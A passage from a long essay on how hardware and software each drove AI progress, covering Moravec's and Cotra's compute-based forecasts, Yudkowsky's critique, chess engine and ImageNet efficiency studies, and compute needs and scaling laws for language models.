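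Hanson doubted the significance of such successes because many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting, believing that speed was the obstacle there. They chose problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Progress in the first group is weak evidence of whether faster computers would have helped with the second.

Swapping programs between old and new computers would settle part of the argument. If a modern program ran well on a 1977 computer, that task had lacked ideas, as McCarthy thought, and if a 1977 program did well on a modern computer, it had lacked speed. But even an efficient modern program might have taken years of experiments on fast machines to discover. Testing that would require comparing groups that worked on the same problem at the same time with very different computers, to see which found the good methods first. Moravec had almost no such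 cases, because hardly anyone in AI had a supercomputer.

### Cotra's moving requirement

Moravec's forecast assumes that the computing power needed stays fixed while its price falls. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a report, usually called "biological anchors", in which the amount needed also falls as algorithms improve. Most of its estimates start from the size of a neural network comparable to the brain. Cotra estimated how many examples such a network would need in training and then how many FLOP the training run would take.

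Alexander (2026) explains in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra took a weighted average of several such guesses. One of the largest, about 10^45 FLOP, was for the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP.

A machine running at Moravec's 10^14 operations a second would need about 32 years to perform the 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3. By his estimate, a human brain does the same amount of computation between birth and the age of 32, but with the software of 2020, that much computation produced a system nowhere near the ability of an adult. Moravec did expect training a system to take more computing power than running it. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would learn from large sets of examples and pass the results on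 to every robot.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). This is an efficiency gain of about 30 percent a year. She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months and deliberately chose a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers could measure their progress on image recognition and work directly to improve it, but could not do that for an AI that did not exist yet. Such an AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

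She combined this rate with forecasts of chip prices and AI spending. According to Alexander's earlier post *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky agreed that the amount of hardware needed for AI must be falling every year, but he objected that the brain gives no information about how much is needed at any particular time. On his account, the date of human-level AI depends on the available computing power, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they know almost nothing about how much is needed at each level of knowledge. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers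 can supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected AI to differ from the brain in its use of computation as much as in its use of energy.

He also applied Cotra's halving time to the past, where it seemed to imply that the techniques of 2006 could have produced professional-level Go play with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. But researchers in 2006 had no good way to use the extra computation, because making a neural network wider hardly helped and very deep networks did not work. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine learning contest, averaged the results of 107 models. The winning team had no standard way to get a better answer by putting the same effort into one large model.

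This is a serious problem for the formula in the first section, which divides today's hardware requirement by software progress. If today's methods stop improving at some point, no amount of hardware is enough, so there is no requirement to divide. Yudkowsky suspected that language models were close to such a point. He guessed that the GPT design, scaled to the size of a brain, would behave like GPT-4 (then unreleased) "but not much better".

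Still, for people who insisted on starting from biology, Yudkowsky suggested picturing a requirement that falls over time. In 1960 the most efficient known way to create AI might have been to rerun evolution on a computer, which would take perhaps 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, had since cut this by about ten orders of magnitude. Further discoveries would bring the figure closer to the computation needed to run one brain. It could then fall below that, because he still believed, as he had in 2001, that slow neurons make the brain wasteful.

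Yudkowsky wrote the essay as an imaginary debate, in which his opponents made one good reply by asking how Cotra's estimate could be both worthless and too high. He admitted that the objection had some merit. He thought the method revealed very little about when AI would arrive, and he separately believed that it would come sooner than Cotra expected.

### How much hardware explains

Carl Shulman replied that Yudkowsky was too dismissive of hardware. He argued that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human effort on AI and its software had grown by only a few, so on plausible ways of dividing the credit, hardware had contributed more to progress than the growth in labour. He also gave hardware some of the credit for better software, because large computers let researchers run more experiments and made it worthwhile to develop computation-heavy methods.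 Shulman thought Moravec's approach was looking pretty good, because the AI boom had arrived at about the scale of computing Moravec had pointed to, though some years late, partly because price-performance had improved more slowly than Moravec expected.

A critic in the same discussion pointed out that a constant number of researchers can keep finding better algorithms year after year, so slow growth in their number does not show that algorithms mattered little. The critic also asked whether old search methods could have matched AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computation.

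Another participant answered that every algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, beyond which the gains shrink quickly. A new algorithm may be only modestly more efficient inside the old range, but it lets researchers use much more hardware. Whether the resulting gain counts as hardware or software is then largely a matter of classification. A project needs both the new algorithm and the money for hardware to make progress.

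### The forecasts in 2026

When Alexander looked back at Cotra's report in February 2026, her forecasts of spending and chip prices had turned out fairly accurate, but her estimate of software progress had been too low. A review by John Crox, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put the gain at about 200 percent a year rather than her 30 percent.

Suppose an AI would have needed 10^35 FLOP with 2020 software, an amount that Cotra thought had about even odds of being enough. Six years of improvement at her rate would reduce this to 2 x 10^34, while six years at 200 percent a year would reduce it to 1.4 x 10^32, about 150 times less. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy target on which researchers had already made the simplest savings, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve. If so, Cotra should have adjusted Hernandez and Brown's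 figure in the other direction.

Crox put the new numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's to include AI that speeds up AI research. The original version gave 2043 for human-level AI, and the corrected one gives 2030. The new date deserves little trust, since it keeps the brain-based requirement that Yudkowsky rejected and replaces one uncertain rate with another. Cotra's error may also reflect a tendency Yudkowsky noted among forecasters to place human-level AI about thirty years away. Her median was 32 years away, and had she used a faster rate, she might have found reasons to change some other number to keep a similar date.

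Yudkowsky's own predictions have a mixed record. Alexander judged that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning and that its progress had remained mostly predictable, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected. The main change was that, from about 2024, models also improved by doing more computation while answering a question. However, current opinion on the date has moved much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Cotra's estimate of 2052.

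The computing power Moravec thought necessary is no longer scarce. Muehlhauser cites a 2015 calculation by AI Impacts that, on Moravec's method, the equivalent of a human brain already cost about $3 an hour. No human-level AI followed, so by then either software was the obstacle or his estimate was too low. Moravec was also wrong about funding. When a reader suggested in 1998 that someone should spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI, he replied that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed it would pay off. He preferred to work patiently until about 2020, when the hardware would be cheap. AI companies instead built giant data centres without waiting for brain-equivalent hardware to fall to $1,000.

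## Chess and image recognition: how far the hardware needed for a fixed result fell

Moravec, Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed about the hardware needed for a system that nobody had built, so they could not check their estimates against a result. Chess and image recognition allow a check, because in each field a team reached a definite goal and others later reached it with far less computation. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network, recognised objects in photographs more accurately than any earlier program.

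### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

A chess program searches a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and picks the move that guarantees the best score however the opponent replies. Early programmers tried instead to copy how people think about chess. In the late 1970s a program named Chess 4.5 showed that fast searching might work better, and in the early 1980s Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, became the first to play at national master level.

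Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a student at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster, as he recalled in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999). He designed a chip that generated chess moves, and in 1985 he, Thomas Anantharaman and Murray Campbell began building ChipTest, which combined the chip with a Sun-3 workstation. ChipTest searched about 50,000 positions a second. More than ten years later, a leading chess program for PCs searched only 15,000 to 20,000, according to the BYTE magazine article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (1997).

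Chess suited special-purpose hardware unusually well, even though Moravec had found such hardware a poor investment. The rules of chess never change, and generating moves is a small, fixed job that a program repeats billions of times.

The students' next machine, Deep Thought, beat Bent Larsen in 1988, the first time a computer had defeated a grandmaster in a regular tournament game. Kasparov easily won both games of a match against it the following year. The project moved to IBM, where the early plan was to build a computer with 1,000 chess processors by 1992. That was too ambitious for a team of three, so they built a smaller machine first.

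| Machine | Hardware | Positions per second | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest, 1986 | Custom move-generating chip and a Sun-3 workstation | 50,000 | Carnegie Mellon |
| ChipTest-M, 1987 | The same machine, rebuilt | 500,000 | Carnegie Mellon |
| Deep Thought II, early 1990s | Up to 24 chess chips | 3 to 5 million | IBM |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 chess chips and 30 workstation processors | 200 million | IBM |

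The search became 4,000 times faster in about eleven years. A university could support the work up to about a hundredth of the final speed, but reaching that speed needed a company that made its own supercomputers and could spend three years designing a chip. Hsu pointed out that at least one computer of the same type had more than 4,000 processors, so IBM could have used the same chips to build a chess machine over a hundred times faster than Deep Blue if a sponsor had been willing to pay.

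More speed might not have been the best use of the money. Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games of their first match, in 1996, but by then he had found its weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily. Hsu therefore put chess knowledge ahead of speed when he revised the chip. He also made the weight of each feature of a position adjustable, so that between games the team could change how the machine played. Further software work could have made the search two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge.

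Deep Blue also depended on software ideas that money could not have replaced. One was alpha-beta pruning, in which the program stops examining replies to a move once it finds one good enough to rule the move out. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move. By Hsu's account, pruning made that search up to 40 billion times faster if the program tried good moves first. Pruning saved no time if the program tried moves in the worst possible order.

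Another idea was to keep searching beyond the normal limit while captures remained, so the program did not stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. This multiplied the number of positions by two to four. In an early measurement, it helped as much as searching four plies deeper (a ply is one move by one player), which could multiply the number of positions by a thousand. By these figures, the idea could help as much as a computer 250 to 500 times as fast.

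### Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop

Hsu expected the next big saving to come from hardware. He thought a redesigned chip, searching about 30 million positions a second, might let a desktop PC or even a laptop beat the world champion. Later programmers achieved something close to this on ordinary processors, mostly through better software.

The evidence comes from *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post by the LessWrong user Hippke. It measures chess strength in Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent of the points in their games. For comparison, Kasparov's rating was about 2850. To imitate slower computers, Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine from 2016, could search. Hippke then measured how the engine's rating fell with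 its speed over 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older engines, and used old benchmarks to match each speed to a MIPS figure and a year.

Stockfish 8's rating fell to Kasparov's when it ran at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994, could run at 70 MIPS. Hippke thought the estimate of computing power was probably accurate to within 20 percent and certainly to within 50 percent.

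Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what his chip did for one position. By that estimate, matching Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second would take a computer of up to 8 million MIPS, almost 120,000 times as powerful as the 486. But this ratio overstates the gain from newer software. Some calculations that take almost no time in a custom circuit are slow on a general processor, and a good programmer would avoid them instead of imitating the chip. Hippke compared engines that all ran on ordinary computers, and put the gain at two to three orders of magnitude, or about ten years of hardware progress.

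The claim that a 486 could have beaten Kasparov is also less certain than the rating makes it seem, because Hippke's ratings come from games between programs, and human opponents adapt. In 1984 the chess master David Levy won 4-0 against Cray Blitz, a supercomputer program of similar playing strength, by exploiting its typical weaknesses. AI Impacts notes that Deep Blue's 1997 win did not prove it was the better player overall, and that the top computer rating did not pass the top human rating until 2006.

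Memory is a smaller problem. Hippke later mentioned giving Stockfish 1 GB of memory, which a 486 could have used but almost never had. Further tests suggested that memory size changed Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

A 486 was adequate for running Stockfish, but for a project with weak hardware, it matters more whether anyone could have written the program in 1994. Developing it on a 486 would have been very slow, because Stockfish's developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and they need many games to detect a small improvement. A 1995 Pentium searched about 6,200 positions a second with Stockfish 8, while a top desktop chip from 2021 searched 71 million. A test that takes one hour on the new chip would take 16 months on the old one, unless the programmer settled for much shallower games.

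The difference is even greater for programs based on neural networks. One commenter on a later chess post cited KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while considering just one line of play per move. Older Go programs could not reach that level even on large clusters, but training KataGo's network on 20-year-old hardware would have been hopeless. Hippke also found that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess engine, lost more strength than Stockfish on slow machines, and that an old computer might not be able to run a large network at all.

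### Better software or software for bigger computers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suspected that such comparisons mixed progress from better methods with progress from adapting programs to bigger computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he proposed two matches to separate them. In one, a new engine would run on less and less hardware until it only just beat an old engine on an old computer. In the other, the old engine would get more and more hardware until it could compete with the new engine on a new computer. If the hardware changed by a larger factor in the second match than in the first, the difference would show how much programs had adapted. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing result.

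*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) provides much of the evidence on how far hardware needs fell for a fixed result in chess. The table also includes a similar test of Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship.

| Old and new engine | Strength at which they were compared | Computation saved by the new engine |
|---|---|---|
| Fritz and Stockfish 8 | Fritz in the 1995 championship | About 50 times |
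| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | Rebel on a modern computer | 800 times |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | Stockfish 3 on a modern computer | About 30 times |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | Stockfish 13 on a modern computer | 32 times |

The two Stockfish versions are eight years apart, and the saving was almost the same whichever one set the standard. Adaptation to bigger computers therefore seems to have mattered little between 2013 and 2021, although one of the two savings was estimated from only ten games and all the games were fast. Good desktop chips became 8 times faster over the same period, so software contributed more than hardware.

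Over a longer period, the saving depends much more on the level of play chosen as the standard. About twenty years of new software cut the hardware needed to play at the level of a 1995 champion by a factor of 50, while hardware for the same job became more than 1,000 times cheaper. The saving from software was 800-fold at the level that Rebel 6, another 1990s engine, reaches on a modern computer. Nobody has measured a saving at the full strength of Stockfish 13, because no practical amount of hardware would let Rebel catch up. When Hippke ran both on the same modern processor, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest.

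Extra hardware helped Rebel less and less, as it does every chess engine. Houdini 3, a top engine of 2013, gained 303 points when its search doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 positions a move, but only 79 when it doubled from about 2 million to 4 million.

Because of these diminishing returns, software doesn't account for a fixed share of the improvement. Rebel was rated 2415 on a 1994 Pentium, and Stockfish 13 is rated 3630 on a modern computer, a difference of 1,215 points. Moving Rebel to the modern computer raises its rating by 274 points, so Hippke attributed 23 percent of the improvement to hardware and 77 percent to software.

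The split changes if the software improves first. Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 2850 on the 486, which was a little slower than that Pentium. Going from Rebel to Stockfish on the old machine would therefore add at least 435 points, and moving to the modern computer would add at most 780. Hardware then accounts for up to 64 percent of the same total gain. The percentages are rough because the calculation combines ratings from separate tests, but the order of the steps clearly makes a big difference.

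### Checking chess against other fields

Grace's result in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) falls between these extremes. She found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and that about half of the gain came from hardware.

Her data were very noisy. The Swedish rating list, for example, showed one large jump in 2008, when its organisers switched to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, appeared. An older analysis by Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn attributed the whole improvement between 1978 and 1989 to faster search. Grace found this implausible, because it would mean eleven years of programming had achieved almost nothing. She also found that, on equivalent hardware, a newer version of the engine Rybka was about 200 points stronger than the one that led the field in 2006.

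A later study, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), attributes a larger share of progress to computing power, between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It also finds that steady gains in performance required exponential growth in computation, as one would expect from the Elo figures for Houdini.

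Grace also found signs of adaptation outside chess. In contests for programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, random problems that had taken over 100 seconds became much quicker to solve between contests, while nearly all those that had taken less than a second became slower. Programmers were apparently improving their methods for large problems at the expense of small ones, although the pattern disappeared when she used a different measure of solving time.

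Software may have improved unusually fast in all these fields. Grace warned that people tend to measure progress where it is happening, and that programmers then aim to do well on the tests. Hernandez and Brown extended her work on industrial planning problems and found that software for solving them had doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years, but the benchmark was designed by the head of Gurobi, a company that sells such software.

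### Repeating AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards, so they didn't need a sponsor like IBM. Chip makers had developed this type of hardware for video games, and players had already paid for most of the engineering. Yudkowsky had hoped a seed AI would get cheap computers in the same way.

The task was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's standard was 79.1 percent "top-5" accuracy, meaning that the right label was among the network's five best guesses in 79.1 percent of cases. To find out how much training later networks needed to match it, Hernandez and Brown did the following:

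1. They trained 15 later designs from scratch, mostly using public code with its suggested settings.
2. They noted how many passes through the 1.28 million training images each network took to match AlexNet.
3. They multiplied the passes by the number of images and by the operations needed for each image.

AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. It needed about 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per image, which gives the 44-fold saving and the halving every 16 months.

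| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11 times | None (2.6 times more) | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet, 2017 | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 22 times | 2 times | 44 times |

Newer networks did not always need less computation. VGG-11 was more accurate than AlexNet by the end of its training, but needed 38 percent more computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The table includes only networks that set a new record for efficiency. The designers of MobileNet and ShuffleNet wanted networks that would run on phones, so much of the saving came from people who had a practical reason to work within tight hardware limits.

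The last improvement, EfficientNet's factor of 1.8 over ShuffleNet, came from a different source: architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs automatically. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, so the 44-fold figure excludes the computation spent on the search. A project can copy the published design without repeating the search, but discovering the design takes enough research compute to test all the failed candidates too.

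### Is an old target too easy?

AlexNet may be a poor baseline for measuring progress, because its makers wanted a record and probably cared little about reaching it with the fewest operations. Much of the 44-fold saving might therefore have come from cutting waste that anyone could have cut in 2012.

Some of the measured saving came from waste in AlexNet's original training. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 points. If training had stopped at 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold saving. Over seven years, that is still a doubling of efficiency about every 17 months, so the waste changes the total saving more than the rate.

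The comparison is also biased in the other direction. Hernandez and Brown judged that AlexNet was the best size for its accuracy. Designers of later networks were aiming for higher accuracy, and nobody had tuned their networks to reach 79.1 percent quickly. Tuning them for that target could only have increased the measured saving.

ResNet-50, a newer target published in 2015, reached 92.9 percent accuracy, and by 2019 EfficientNet-b1 could match it with a tenth of the computation. Efficiency doubled every 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet. This is good evidence that the rate did not depend on choosing an old and easy standard, at least within image recognition.

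The objection is stronger for the large savings that appear soon after a first success. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, originally trained for ten months while the game's makers changed its rules about every two weeks. Two months after the original's match, OpenAI had trained a new version from scratch on the final rules that played as well with a fifth of the computation. Some of that saving came from not having to adapt to rule changes, so the fivefold gain in two months is a poor guide to the rate of later progress.

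FLOP counts are an imperfect guide to training time. ShuffleNet saves operations by leaving out many of the connections in a network, but graphics chips work best on large, dense blocks of arithmetic, so a network that needs 21 times fewer operations may not run 21 times faster. If training time fell by the full factor of 44, a week of training would take less than four hours on the same cards, but a real project should expect it to take longer. However, the 44-fold figure also leaves out gains from less precise arithmetic and from programs that keep the chip busier.

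None of these corrections eliminates the fall in required computation. Software alone cut the computation needed for the final training run, for a fixed level of image recognition, by a factor of roughly 30 to 44 in seven years. The rate for other tasks could be quite different. Translation improved faster, needing 61 times less computation after three years, while Hernandez and Brown thought the same techniques might do little for some kinds of reasoning. They chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and had clearly improved, which is the selection problem that Grace described.

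Their method also cannot measure progress towards a result that no system has achieved. For example, they guessed that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computation. The invention of AlphaGo would then have saved more than all the later refinements they measured, but nobody would pay to train such a large DQN to check. For this reason they thought the 44-fold figure probably understated software progress. A seed AI project still cannot count on a saving from a method that nobody has found.

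Hernandez and Brown also multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018. They estimated that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times as much effective computation as in 2012, but called this estimate speculative. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* still tracks the fall in computation needed for fixed abilities in 2026, now mostly for language models, whose largest training runs need far more hardware than two graphics cards.

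## Language models: small experiments and large training runs

The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from researchers with modest hardware, as AlexNet did. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team at Google developed it for translation and trained it on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors (GPUs). The smaller of their two main models took 12 hours and 3.3 x 10^18 FLOP to train, and scored 27.3 on a standard test of English-to-German translation. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, scored 26.4 and took 23 times as much computation to train. The larger Transformer took three and a half days to train and scored 28.4.

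The Transformer also suited much bigger machines than the team had. Many older language networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time. A 50-word sentence took 50 consecutive steps, and extra processors could not reduce that number. Each layer of a Transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so the number of consecutive steps does not depend on the sentence's length. This change from serial to parallel work suited GPUs, which do parallel work best, but it was the opposite of what Yudkowsky had proposed in 2001, when he hoped to save hardware by turning the brain's parallel work into serial work for a fast chip.

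Later teams took advantage of this. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) puts the final training run of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B at 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s. The larger Transformer had taken 672 GPU-hours on much slower chips. If the H100s ran at a third of their full speed, Meta's run took about 3.7 x 10^25 FLOP, or 1.6 million times as much as the larger Transformer. The 2017 machine would have needed more than 15,000 years to complete Meta's run.

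### What 36 innovations needed

The Transformer could be an exception, because a modern language model also depends on dozens of smaller inventions. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much research compute went into 36 of them. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and wanted to know whether governments could slow AI research by limiting access to computing power.

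He started from two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and their predecessors, because the developers had described their training in detail. He listed the methods the developers had used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For the paper that introduced each method, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in it, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

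| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the experiments | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Splits text into common fragments | 9 x 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Processes all the words in a passage at once | 4 x 10^19 | 85 |
| PTD-P, 2021 | Spreads one training run over thousands of GPUs | Negligible | 479,000 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Does the Transformer's main calculation while moving less data | 6 x 10^20 | 2,540 |
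| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | Divide a budget between model size and training text | 1.1 x 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention, 2024 | Reduces the memory a running model needs | 1.6 x 10^23 | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 used almost no FLOP. Most of these rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. They could still require a lot of hardware for a short time. PTD-P used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, and a group with eight GPUs could not have done the same work over a longer period, because the aim was to make thousands of chips work together.

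Among the other 27, the FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Computation per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation nearly doubled each year.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap. About half used no more FLOP than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. He thought his count probably exaggerated their effect, since researchers with less hardware would use it more carefully.

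Most of the encouraging evidence for a project with weak hardware comes from the older entries. With a cap of 10^22 FLOP, 23 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 would have been possible, but only one of the eight from 2024. The results for the hardware cap are even less informative about recent work, because Barnett had no hardware speed for any of those eight. Some of the increase surely reflects what rich laboratories could afford, and a poorer team might have made the same discoveries with smaller experiments. If the trends continued, Barnett expected the median innovation in 2028 to need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, though the FLOP figure excludes innovations that use almost none. The example project in the first section would have to spend its entire $1 million to buy 10^24 FLOP.

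His figures also leave out much of the resources that research uses. They cover the published experiments behind successful ideas but omit failed attempts. If a team tried nine bad ideas for every good one, and each took the same resources, the total would be ten times as high. The figures cover the paper that introduced a method, but often not the later, larger experiments that showed it still worked at scale. For the Transformer, they include the 2017 translation experiments but none of the work that turned it into a general language model. They also omit the earlier research that each paper built on.

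Barnett's choice of models adds further uncertainty because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep many of their methods secret, and those methods may have needed more hardware to develop. He also excluded everything after pre-training, such as the reinforcement learning that improves a model's reasoning. These later stages had mostly used less computation, but he warned that this could change. His totals are therefore best read as a minimum for the computation researchers used, not for the computation the discoveries required.

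### Predicting a large run from small ones

A laboratory cannot test every idea at full size. It trains a series of small models instead and looks for a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the computation used to train it. The usual measure of performance is loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. In a common form of the law, the loss above this floor shrinks by the same percentage every time computation rises tenfold:

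*Loss = floor + constant / FLOP^exponent*

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted such a law to Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used a floor of 1.9 and found an exponent of 0.093. Their models had a loss of about 5.3 at 10^15 FLOP. The law can then predict the loss of a run with 10^22 FLOP:

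1. At 10^15 FLOP, the loss is 5.3 - 1.9 = 3.4 above the floor.
2. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies that 3.4 by 10^-0.093, or about 0.807.
3. Going from 10^15 to 10^22 FLOP takes seven tenfold increases, which leave 3.4 x 0.807^7 = 0.76.
4. Adding the floor back gives a predicted loss of 2.66.

This method magnifies small errors. Another team ran similar experiments and found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. With an exponent of 0.106, the same calculation gives a loss of 2.52. If the true exponent is 0.093, reaching 2.52 takes almost ten times as much computation, so a project that had raised $10 million for its final training run would need nearly $100 million.

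Laboratories reduce this risk by extrapolating from larger models. Barnett estimates that Meta's scaling experiments for Llama 3 used 6.6 x 10^22 FLOP. That is about 1/560 of the compute for the later 405B run, which the experiments helped Meta predict, but 1,650 times the compute for all the experiments in the Transformer paper.

Researchers can predict a model's loss correctly and still not know what the model will be able to do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that performance on measures like loss improves continuously, while a practical ability such as solving programming problems may appear suddenly. A seed AI project would want to know when its program becomes good at redesigning itself, but might not be able to predict this from a smooth loss curve.

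### When small tests mislead

The best-known mistake of this kind was in the scaling laws themselves. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of their extra computation on larger models and relatively little on more training text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. Their result became known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

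According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced Kaplan's error to several causes, including the small size of the models, some parameters missing from the count, and a warm-up period that stayed the same length in every run. The two rules are similarly efficient within the range Kaplan tested. Their efficiency differs more in larger runs, so more tests at the original size would not have exposed the problem. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the size of a typical notable model in 2023, following Kaplan's rule would have required 3.7 times as much computation for the same result. A $10 million run that followed the rule would therefore waste about $7 million. How much developers actually wasted is unclear, because many never said which rule they followed.

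Small tests can also undervalue a good idea. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a change to the Transformer that saves memory. Researchers tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that memory didn't limit, and saw little benefit. It became important once models grew large enough for memory to limit them. A small team comparing designs by training loss alone would have had no reason to keep it.

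Ideas that work in small experiments also seem to fail often at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The essay adds that someone could have thought of training GPT-2 to reason, but that it would probably have been a waste of time.

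It can be hard to tell whether the ranking of two methods has changed with scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared training recipes from different years at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. NeoX, a later recipe, beat GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets and lost at the largest. Patel and Han suspected that noise in their test, rather than scale, caused the reversal, because NeoX still predicted a separate collection of text better than GPT-2's recipe did. More runs at the largest budget might settle the question, but a poorly funded project is least able to afford them.

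Tom Davidson, whose forecasting model extended Cotra's, doubts that this is a serious obstacle. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that software progress has not slowed even though very few groups can train at the largest scale. Josephson replied that a leading laboratory's small experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal effects that an independent researcher would miss. Both could be right, since researchers don't need a full-size run to find a good method, but the smallest useful experiment may still be getting bigger.

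### How fast the requirement is falling

Estimates of software progress in language models vary much more than those for image recognition. A 2024 study of pre-training from 2012 to 2023, led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI, found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about threefold each year. Over the whole period, that made training about 22,000 times more efficient.

A newer estimate has to deal with the fact that a test becomes useless once every good model does well on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed a simple relationship:

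*Ability = k x log(training FLOP) + b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more computation and *b* is the quality of the software. Models in one generation of Meta's Llama share the same methods and data, so *k* can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within a generation. The average across three generations was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

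This figure depends on 12 Llama models. The second generation alone gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The formula also assumes that better software saves the same proportion of computation in small and large runs. Ho and colleagues recognised that this might be wrong but had too little data to test it.

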